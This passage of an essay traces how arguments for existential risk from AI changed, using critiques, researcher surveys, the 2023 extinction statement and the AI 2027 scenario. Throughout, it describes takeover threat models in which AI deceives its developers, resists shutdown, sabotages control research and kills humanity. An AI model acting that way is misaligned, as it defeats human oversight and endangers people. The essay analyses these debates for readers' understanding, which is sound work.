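Christiano's essay was part of a wider change. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: misalignment as the source of the danger, the assumption of a sudden jump in capability, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. Newer arguments kept some of these features and dropped others.

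According to Adamczewski, Bostrom's argument relied on the jump in AI capabilities in three ways. Without it, no single system would be far enough ahead of its rivals to take control. Developers could also learn by trial and error, because weaker systems would make similar mistakes and do less harm. And deception would be less of a surprise, because some earlier AI would have tried to hide its goals and failed.

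Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept misalignment. In their version, the gap between the leading AI and the next one matters less than the gap between AI systems in general and people. Others dropped misalignment and argued that people might misuse AI, that it could make war between great powers more likely, or that competition might destroy much of what people value. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. He wanted people who prioritized AI risk to say which argument had actually persuaded them.

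Many of Adamczewski's ideas came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. Garfinkel explained his doubts in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had found the classic arguments convincing at first, but by then thought several steps needed fixing.

One was Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, which moves from the claim that most goals would make an AI seek resources and resist shutdown to the fear that the AI people build will do so. Garfinkel replied that the same reasoning would have us expect aeroplanes to fly with open windows. If a plane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations has every window closed, yet engineers choose that one every time. To predict what people will build, one has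 to consider how they choose among the possible designs as well as count them.

The example shows a real gap, but it works best for faults that engineers can see. An open window is easy to spot and would make a plane perform badly, whereas Christiano's influence-seeking AI would perform well and nobody would know how to look for its fault. That fault is like a window that appears closed on the ground and opens at cruising altitude. Engineers would find even such a window after a few flights, so the question is whether AI developers will get enough survivable tests to find the fault in their systems.

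Garfinkel thought that they probably would if progress was gradual. Less capable AIs would be in use in the economy and in government long before any AI could destroy the world, and some of them would go wrong and do limited damage. He conceded that seeing a problem coming doesn't guarantee that people will deal with it, as climate change shows. But people are still better off than if the climate had changed completely overnight.

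He also doubted that human values are especially hard to give to a machine. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a face, but AI systems learn to do it from examples, and he asked why they couldn't learn what people want in the same way. This challenges Bostrom's comparison between valuing human welfare and valuing the decimals of pi, because if a system can learn values from examples, it doesn't matter much which of the two is easier to write down. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and that understanding could make it more dangerous, just as a con artist is more dangerous for understanding what the victim wants.

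Garfinkel was also dissatisfied with the newer arguments. He found some of them more plausible, but many consisted of "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and he wasn't comfortable with millions of dollars and many people's careers depending on them. He disagreed with the arguments that someone had worked out in detail. He still supported more work on AI safety, because the concerns were plausible and few people were studying them.

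Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) reply to these criticisms in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They accept that technology has rarely advanced in sudden jumps, since a slightly worse version usually comes first. But they argue that the case for AI risk doesn't depend on a jump, and cite Christiano's scenarios to show that misaligned AI could also lead to disaster under steady progress.

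Other critics had questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent with goals. Eric Drexler, for example, proposed that it might consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. Burden and colleagues think this would be safer but may not last, because companies would have a reason to build a general agent. Such an agent would probably be more profitable, just as a system that pursues a goal would be better at trading shares than one that doesn't.

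They find the evidence on Garfinkel's point about instrumental convergence unclear. Gradual progress would give developers time to notice bad behaviour and correct it. But an AI's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if its other abilities did not, and the early warnings could then stop when developers most needed them.

Burden and colleagues conclude that each disputed premise is either unnecessary or leaves the argument "at least plausible". Bostrom claimed much more in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that catastrophe was the default outcome. The most rigorous evaluation that Burden and colleagues cite put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. A 5% risk of extinction can be an excellent reason to work on the problem, but it is not enough to defend Bostrom's argument.

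### A conclusion that outlives its argument

Suppose a detective accuses the butler because of a fingerprint on the safe. When the print turns out to be the cook's, the detective remains just as sure but now cites the butler's gambling debts. The debts may be good evidence, but we can reasonably wonder whether the detective would have accused the butler whatever the evidence showed.

Ngo raises this worry about AI risk in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He had attended a conference where people gave surprisingly different reasons for working on the problem, and he counted six arguments that one could accept or reject separately. They included Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original case, Christiano's account of an economy run by AI, and the danger of misuse. Another was that no human could be trusted with absolute power for millions of years, so even an AI that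 faithfully carried out someone's wishes might ruin the future. Yet another was that AI will have huge effects, so it is worth finding out how to influence them.

Ngo thought it was "a warning sign for motivated cognition" when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons for them change, especially if people in the field regard the conclusions as socially important. Having several arguments for a conclusion normally makes it more likely to be true, but these six support each other less than independent arguments would because, as Ngo noted, most of them grew out of the first.

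He then offered a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion, crediting it to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have feared that governments would use them deliberately, or that the weapons would go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilize politics. A campaign against them in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety researchers were in 2019, but its overall concern would still have been right.

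The comparison shows that a sound worry can have many different arguments behind it. It doesn't show that worries with many different arguments are usually sound, since Ngo chose a case where we know the danger was real. Believers in doomsday prophecies have also found new reasons to expect the end after the old ones failed.

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, an early contributor to the field told him that the suspicion was unfair, saying that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the beginning, but their supporters hadn't written them up clearly. Ngo answered that he was assessing the field as a whole and suggested three explanations for the change.

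The first explanation was that newcomers had joined because of the original arguments, then rejected them and found others. The second was that some of the original advocates had changed their minds. The third was that the early advocates had always held a wider range of views, but had overemphasized some of them or been misunderstood by readers. Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these accounted for most of the change. He considered the first two weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, because they imply that the original arguments were not as good as they had seemed.

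The contributor replied that people in any young field change their minds, so the changes should count against AI safety only if there were more of them than one would expect in a field that really mattered. Ngo answered that he had discovered more changes than he had known about, so he now thought a little less of the original arguments, which slightly reduced his confidence in the conclusion. The two positions are compatible, because someone who had always expected a lot of revision had no reason to become less confident, but Ngo had expected less.

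The written record gives the third explanation some support, because at least some of the newer arguments were made before anyone examined the original one. Bostrom described a world ruined by competition in 2002, and Christiano said that his own concerns weren't new.

The first explanation is the most troubling, because it involves a selection effect. People who came to the field for Bostrom's argument, stopped believing it and found no replacement would mostly have left and written about something else. Those who remained to write new arguments were those who still believed the conclusion. Even if all of them reasoned honestly, an outsider would see a field whose arguments kept changing while its conclusion stayed the same.

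Another commenter suggested a more favourable explanation to Ngo. AI systems had succeeded at narrow tasks, which made it look easier to build powerful AI piece by piece, so the argument no longer needed a machine that redesigned itself. Burden and colleagues similarly credit the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with giving researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Deep learning could have disappointed people, as earlier methods had. To the extent that researchers changed their scenarios because it succeeded, they were responding to evidence, although that evidence bears more directly on how a disaster might happen than on whether one will.

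Matthew Barnett took the suspicion further in another online debate, which began with the claim that most people who had seriously engaged with the arguments for AI risk accepted them. Barnett said that he had engaged with them and remained sceptical. If the old arguments were sound, he said, he would have expected researchers to refine them rather than shift to new ones.

A critic answered that discovering a new problem doesn't refute an old one. If a researcher describes a danger that Bostrom overlooked, *Superintelligence* is incomplete, but its arguments may still be correct. The critic's example was that training might give an AI a different goal from the one the training rewards. Barnett regarded this as only a refinement, because it splits the old problem of giving an AI the right goal into two stages. He didn't regard Christiano's "whimper" as a refinement, and he doubted that Bostrom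 had had it in mind.

They also disagreed about how much the book depends on one project racing ahead. The critic pointed out that a superintelligence could have harmful goals, and a reason to acquire resources, whether or not it had rivals. Barnett replied that Bostrom needed a single project far ahead of the others to explain why people had to solve everything in advance. Bostrom had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. Barnett said that if progress was gradual, the children would start with small firecrackers and see them get stronger. A minor disaster would occur, and people would tighten their safety standards.

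Someone then asked what would happen when the firecrackers learned to improve themselves. Barnett thought that this too would come gradually, since people have used technology to build better technology for thousands of years. Other participants doubted that warnings would be enough. They asked whether the world would agree to stop, and how long it would take to build a safe system while everyone else continued. Barnett had also argued that it was hard to do useful safety work so early, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Another critic replied that, if so, people would be less prepared and the risk would be higher.

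Barnett thought it likely that human values would lose out through competition and gradual change, whether or not there were technical errors. This is quite close to Christiano's first scenario, so the debate was more about whether the classic arguments had given good reasons to think AI might end badly than about whether it might.

Barnett was right that researchers should have lost some confidence when they gave up the assumption of a sudden jump. Suppose Bostrom's argument had raised someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 50%. After rejecting it, that person should have returned to about 5% before considering Christiano's argument. That argument might then have raised their estimate again, but it would be suspicious if they had stayed at 50% throughout. Garfinkel's confidence clearly fell. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his median outcome was that people would solve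 the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Five scenarios and no favourite

By 2021 the field had no standard scenario. That year Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them answered. The surveyors described five scenarios and asked the researchers how likely each was to have been the cause, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe.

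| Scenario | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A single superintelligence takes over, as in Bostrom's book | 10% | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems take over (Christiano's second part) | 12% | 16% |
| Systems pursue measurable proxies until humans lose control (Christiano's first part) | 12.5% | 18% |
| People misuse AI | 10% | 17% |
| AI makes a catastrophic war between humans more likely or worse | 10% | 15% |

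The medians are too close together to rank the scenarios by. The means are well above the medians, so some researchers must have given the scenario they thought most likely far more than 10%, and they differed on which scenario that was. The similar medians therefore don't show that each researcher considered all five about equally likely. Burden and colleagues say that the researchers disagreed considerably and that most were also very uncertain about their own estimates.

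One of the surveyors later used these figures to correct skluug, who had treated Yudkowsky and Christiano as representative of the field when defending the comparison with *The Terminator*. The means for the two scenarios most like the film, the single superintelligence and the influence-seeking systems, add up to 32%, against 50% for the other three. skluug accepted the correction.

These percentages don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since the researchers had to assume that one had happened. The researchers had also chosen to work on the problem, and they answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released. But a sudden takeover like Skynet's did not stand out in their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films had determined what the whole field imagined.

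## Professional standing and the 2023 statement on extinction

The researchers who weighed those five scenarios in 2021 already worked on AI risk professionally. Most people who worked on AI did not, and many of them thought the subject slightly disreputable. In 2011, a writer for Time magazine assured readers that the Singularity was "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", but admitted that ideas about superintelligent machines set off an "intellectual gag reflex".

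In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The argument behind the joke is that nobody lives on Mars, so nobody knows what a crowded Mars would need, and planning for it now would waste effort. Whether this also holds for AI depends on how soon powerful systems will arrive and how long people need to prepare. But the joke also makes anyone who raises the question look like a crank, whether or not Ng was right about the timing.

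In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) thought the two camps disagreed mainly about timing. Some wanted guidelines for AI research immediately and others found the best-known scenarios too futuristic to worry about, but few doubted where the technology was heading. Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Yann LeCun also denies that a superintelligence would want to preserve itself. But Rees's view implies that faster progress should change the minds of people who shared Ng's reason.

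Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked in 2020 why technical research plans rarely discussed existential risk at length. In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they point out that science fiction popularized the idea before researchers examined it, and that the press still relied on the fiction, which deterred some academics. They also give three other reasons. The survival of humanity is too big a project for any single researcher, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do, and most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, so people cited those to justify it. Any of these reasons would produce the same lack of discussion, and Critch and Krueger don't estimate how much each contributed.

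Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, was blunter in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025). He said that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on keeping AI's goals in line with human ones as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

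### What researchers said in private

Researchers who answered anonymously in the same period were much less dismissive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* cites a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Asked about the long-run effect of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median estimate of a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Nearly half (48%) wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

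It is strange for researchers not to talk about a one-in-twenty chance that their own profession ends in disaster. They may have feared looking foolish, or believed that the danger was decades away and someone else's responsibility. Only about a fifth of the researchers whom the surveyors contacted replied, though, and those interested in the question may have been more likely to answer.

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked about two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off.

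In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Those who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people.

The researchers with the most standing were the most sympathetic to the risk arguments, which counts against the idea that researchers dismissed the risk to protect their standing. Perhaps they had the least to lose from holding an unfashionable opinion. They may also have better understood how fast the technology was moving, since a higher h-index was weakly correlated with expecting advanced AI sooner. But Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the strong correlations could be due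 to chance. Researchers also risk little by agreeing with an argument in a private conversation.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he no longer believed that machines would take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people.

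He gave fairly specific reasons. For years he had told people it would be a long time before an AI could explain why a joke was funny, and then one of Google's language models did. He was also struck that these models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that they might have a better way of learning. Finally, thousands of copies of a model can each train on different data and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do.

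How models compare with the brain depends on the measure. A model stores more knowledge per connection than a brain does, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a model. Still, Hinton was responding to results that could have turned out otherwise, and he gave up a forecast that had suited his employer and his life's work.

However, the evidence Hinton had seen was of ability. A program that can explain a joke gives people a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show that such AI would take control. To support that claim, Hinton relied on the older argument from instrumental convergence, saying that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost everything.

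Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. He must have had chances to hear the argument, since Krueger had been working on it at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. By his own account, Bengio had known of the risk for years and set it aside. He had thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and he also suspected a psychological reason, that people want to feel good about their work and avoid evidence that it may do harm.

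Bengio was describing his own motives, and unflatteringly, so his testimony is stronger than the usual guesses about what other people fear. But he was looking back after changing his mind, and people who do that can judge their former selves too harshly. In 2015, "too far away" was a respectable reason to work on something else. He would also have wanted to feel good about his work if the risk had been imaginary, so his account helps to explain why he paid the risk little attention but doesn't show how large it is.

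LeCun saw the same chatbots arrive and still considers the risk effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Anyone who relies only on the 2018 Turing Award to decide whom to believe will therefore find its winners split two to one, with Hinton and Bengio worried about the risk.

### One sentence and several hundred names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 350 people had signed the statement when it appeared.

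The organizers openly wanted to change what people felt able to say. They wrote in the preamble that it could be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to make it widely known how many experts took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that even people in AI believed there were only a handful of "doomers", although many researchers had been worried in private.

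Suppose every tenant in a block of flats smells gas, but each says nothing because the neighbours seem calm. If thirty of them signed a notice about the smell, each tenant could usefully learn that others smell it too, but not where the leak is. If most of the thirty had signed because a retired gas engineer in the building was worried, their signatures would be weaker evidence than thirty independent reports.

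The 2023 statement contained no argument, probability or scenario, which is presumably why so many people could sign it. Someone who feared a takeover by misaligned AI could sign next to someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. The statement was good evidence that some serious researchers worried about extinction. But as evidence of the danger itself, it was only as strong as the signatories' reasons, and many signatories had been reading and listening to one another, so their views were not fully independent.

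Some signatories ran the companies building the technology. Critics suspected them of advertising, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. That suspicion is less plausible for Hinton, who had just resigned, or for Bengio, who ran a university institute.

Surveys can distinguish what researchers believed from what they were willing to sign. The research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 question in 2022 and in the autumn of 2023, and the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was still 5% both times. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task moved much earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

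So in 2023 the typical researcher expected powerful AI much sooner than before, but didn't think disaster was any more likely. That fits Hinton's and Bengio's accounts, in which the new systems changed their minds mainly about timing. It also suggests that the statement brought out a concern that had been there for years. Different people answered each survey, though, and 5% is the sort of round number that people choose when they have no idea. A median can also hide strong opinions at either end. According to Field, roughly 40% of the respondents to the largest of these surveys put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

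### What persuades machine learning researchers

If professional standing influences researchers, their response to an argument should depend on who makes it. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

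The researchers preferred technical material that people in machine learning had written for their colleagues. A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first. A talk by Gates and an essay by the language model researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, ranked last. In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers and complained of philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on fear.

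One reader of the results thought most of these comments were really about status. The reader said that the same claim "makes you think" when it comes from someone you respect but is "speculative" when it comes from a stranger, and suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be time or money to try it.

However, the ranking doesn't follow status very closely. Russell wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI and still finished behind Gates, who isn't an AI researcher. Other readers gave the simpler explanation that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk. Steinhardt argues that AI systems develop surprising new abilities as they grow, which most machine learning researchers would accept, whereas many of them reject Carlsmith's conclusion. The participants may have preferred the material that was easiest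 to accept. Nobody measured whether any of it changed their minds, so an excellent article on another subject might have won.

Field did measure opinions before and after reading. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the 111 people in his sample were academics. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random: an extract from Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Readers found Russell's extract the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a clear margin. Only 87 people remained by that stage, split across four groups, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

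Conversation seems to have had more effect than reading. When Gates wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Some may have answered out of politeness to a person they had enjoyed talking to. Oddly, none of the 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on the problem.

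### Ignorance, or disagreement?

Only 21% of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew less about it were more likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and he partly blames a public debate full of cartoonish versions of the risks, such as *The Terminator*.

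People who knew the term were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap looks larger on some narrower questions. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity made almost no difference to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that they should.

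Ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and presumably chose it because they were worried. Even ten people can produce a weak correlation in a sample of this size. Field also concedes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

Sceptics could make the opposite argument, because people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced machine learning tool, were more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Each side can therefore claim that the other is less well informed. Respondents could also know an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than knew the technical name for the argument.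 Some will have worked it out for themselves, and others may have got the idea from films such as *2001*.

In a much larger survey at University College London, Ananya Karanam and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, with 10.6% of the answers. Only 3.4% were about existential risk, and another 4% were about aligning and controlling AI, which many people would count as the same problem. One respondent wrote that the worry was people misusing "stupid" AI, not a machine like HAL or Skynet.

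Karanam calls the result a corrective to the headlines, and it does show that most researchers don't share the signatories' priority. But each researcher was asked for a main worry and gave no probability, so the result doesn't show that most of them think extinction is unlikely. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening.

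### Who earns respect inside AI safety

By 2025, AI safety research had become respectable in places that used to avoid it. Saphra told the publication Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. The desire for status can distort judgement in a popular field too, but there people gain status by agreeing that the danger is serious.

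Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, studied how ideas spread among people who work on AI safety. They describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They say it grew out of the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

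Ahmed and her colleagues focus on online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at a technology company and spends evenings reading papers that other members have posted. By then the student's friends, career and reading all come from the same community. A forecast that members quote to one another can come to seem like a fact, and newcomers learn from the prizes which questions the community considers important.

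Much of this would be true of any young science, and physicists also have conferences, mentors and prizes. It becomes a problem if the community rewards only agreement, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments substantially changed its estimates of AI risk, in either direction. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could award the prize.

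Funding still comes from few sources. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Researchers often share offices, friends and homes with the people who fund their work or build the systems they study. Many publish on forums where colleagues respond within hours, faster than peer review, but most comments come from people who already share their assumptions.

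In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), 17 safety experts discussed what their own movement had got wrong. Nine thought it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, eight called it too insular, and four said its members did too little independent thinking. Alex Turner spoke of "hero worship" of figures such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realizing it.

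The movement is not completely conformist. McLean's interviews found more disagreement than expected. Two experts explicitly rejected the standard story of takeover by misaligned AI, while seven accepted it to some degree. But everyone in the sample took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available. Conformity may be stronger on whether AI could be catastrophic than on how, because people who think it couldn't be rarely stay in the movement long enough to be interviewed.

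*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the AI safety community gives more credit for rigour and "lone genius" technical work than for building organizations or coordinating people. That could favour scenarios centred on a difficult technical problem over ones in which institutions slowly fail, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In 2020 Krueger and Critch had treated the association with science fiction as an obstacle. But Krueger later told McLean that the field was too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which gets people's attention and makes the concern clear. Two of the other experts still wanted less jargon that sounded like science fiction.

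### "Doomer" as an insult

People in the technology industry can still lose respect for worrying about AI. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down or regulate it. The word suggests a timid pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. In Sun's account, the industry admires founders who announce that they will automate all human labour, or who sell software under the slogan "Cheat on everything".

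Sun thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work and has been very effective in Washington. The rush of applicants to MATS suggests it has not put everyone off. Sun also says technical safety research has suffered less than policy work, partly because pioneers like Hinton have spoken up. If so, the standing of a few eminent people now protects technical researchers more than it helps people who want laws.

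People can also use "doomer" as an insult while believing the takeover scenario. Sun met researchers who expected mass unemployment, and some who thought their technology might kill everyone, and they were building it anyway. A few influential people told her that they cared little whether humans stayed in charge. One was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things. Among such people, calling someone a "doomer" is more a criticism of anyone who would try to prevent a takeover than a claim that one is improbable.

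Journalists have a different reputation to protect. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it's just marketing, because the press remembers the broken promises of cryptocurrency. An editor afraid of looking gullible may demand better evidence, which is healthy, or reject a true story because it sounds like an advertisement.

Sun spoke to a limited number of people and doesn't give counts, so her interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest why public statements from inside the companies are hard to interpret. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. Concerns that staff publish despite the higher bar therefore deserve some extra weight, and their silence is weaker evidence of a lack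 of concern than it would be elsewhere.

Suppose employees of an AI company warned that its unreleased models were unsafe. They would be in a better position to judge than most of the 2023 statement's signatories, because they would have worked with systems that outsiders can't examine. They would also have jobs and shares to lose if development stopped. On the other hand, some people join such companies because they already fear AI, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. If the company published its safety test results, outsiders could rely much less on the employees' standing or on guesses about their motives.

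## AI 2027 and gradual disempowerment, two scenarios published in 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental work, might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which the race can end with AI killing nearly everyone. Two months earlier, six other researchers had posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, an academic paper in which people lose control of their future without any AI rebelling.

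"AI 2027" tells a story with dates, dollar figures and biological weapons that kill most of humanity, while "Gradual Disempowerment" is a paper with numbered claims and footnotes. Both sound sophisticated, but in different ways, which shows how a scenario's style can affect who believes it.

### A story with dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) made *AI 2027* as concrete as they could because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Lifland, a forecaster, ranks first on a leaderboard kept by the research organization RAND. Their co-authors included Thomas Larsen, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

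In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, its systems make its progress on software 50% faster. A year later, they can do nearly all of its programming, and Chinese spies steal its leading model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and OpenBrain goes from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year.

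The systems also develop goals of their own. OpenBrain's researchers notice signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work on controlling it. The company carries on, so an employee resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then has to vote on whether to slow down, knowing China is only a few months behind.

If the committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. American and Chinese AIs run special zones where robots build more robots, and the two governments sign a peace deal that serves the machines. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill them with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and gets an AI that does what its makers want.

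In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors spent some time trying to write a happy ending that relied less on luck, but couldn't find a believable way for governments to allow enough time if making AI safe took more than a few months. Writing a scenario out in full is useful for finding such problems, because the writers have to say what each government does next and can't just hope that "governments will cooperate." But the result also depends partly on what five people could imagine.

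The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They held about 25 role-playing exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They also published long forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress. Lifland says that the forecast about dates came late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning, so the story does not simply illustrate the forecasts. Moving the story by a year would have meant too much rewriting.

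Kokotajlo had predicted huge training budgets and American controls on chip exports in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is a good reason to listen to him about the pace of AI, but it doesn't test his views on whether AI would turn against people.

### Why detail persuades

Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. In a scenario of five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that every step so far has happened falls to 64% after two steps, 51% after three, 41% after four and 33% after five. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the whole story is about 80% likely, when it is twice as likely to fail as to come true. Each step would have to be almost 96% likely for the whole story to be 80% likely.

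People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although relations break off in every future where both events happen. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

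*AI 2027* includes details that its own writers thought unlikely. The story's AIs come to want power and resources for their own sake, and Lifland, one of the co-authors, recalls giving that particular goal a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%. He thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Many of his co-authors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the story. Even at 50%, the two details together have only a 5 to 10% chance, and the theft, the leaked memo and the year make the full story less likely still.

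A story built from the most likely event at every point can still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something really strange happens. In any one month, the best guess is that nothing strange will happen. But the chance of 24 normal months in a row is 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 48%, so a two-year story with no surprises is probably wrong. A realistic story has to include some strange event, but any particular one will probably be the wrong one.

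Lifland replies that the story should get the main points roughly right, and that any detailed account of the future will include unlikely specifics. The story is one example of many possible paths. If someone predicts that you will be late for work on Friday because the number 12 bus will break down on the bridge, they will almost certainly be wrong about the bus. But if there are a hundred ways to be late, each with a 0.3% chance, and only one can happen on a given morning, you have a 30% chance of being late.

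Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic by forgetting that an event could happen in other ways. They can divide it into twenty steps, give each a reasonable-sounding 80%, and conclude that it has a chance of about 1%. That conclusion holds only if the event can't happen any other way and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

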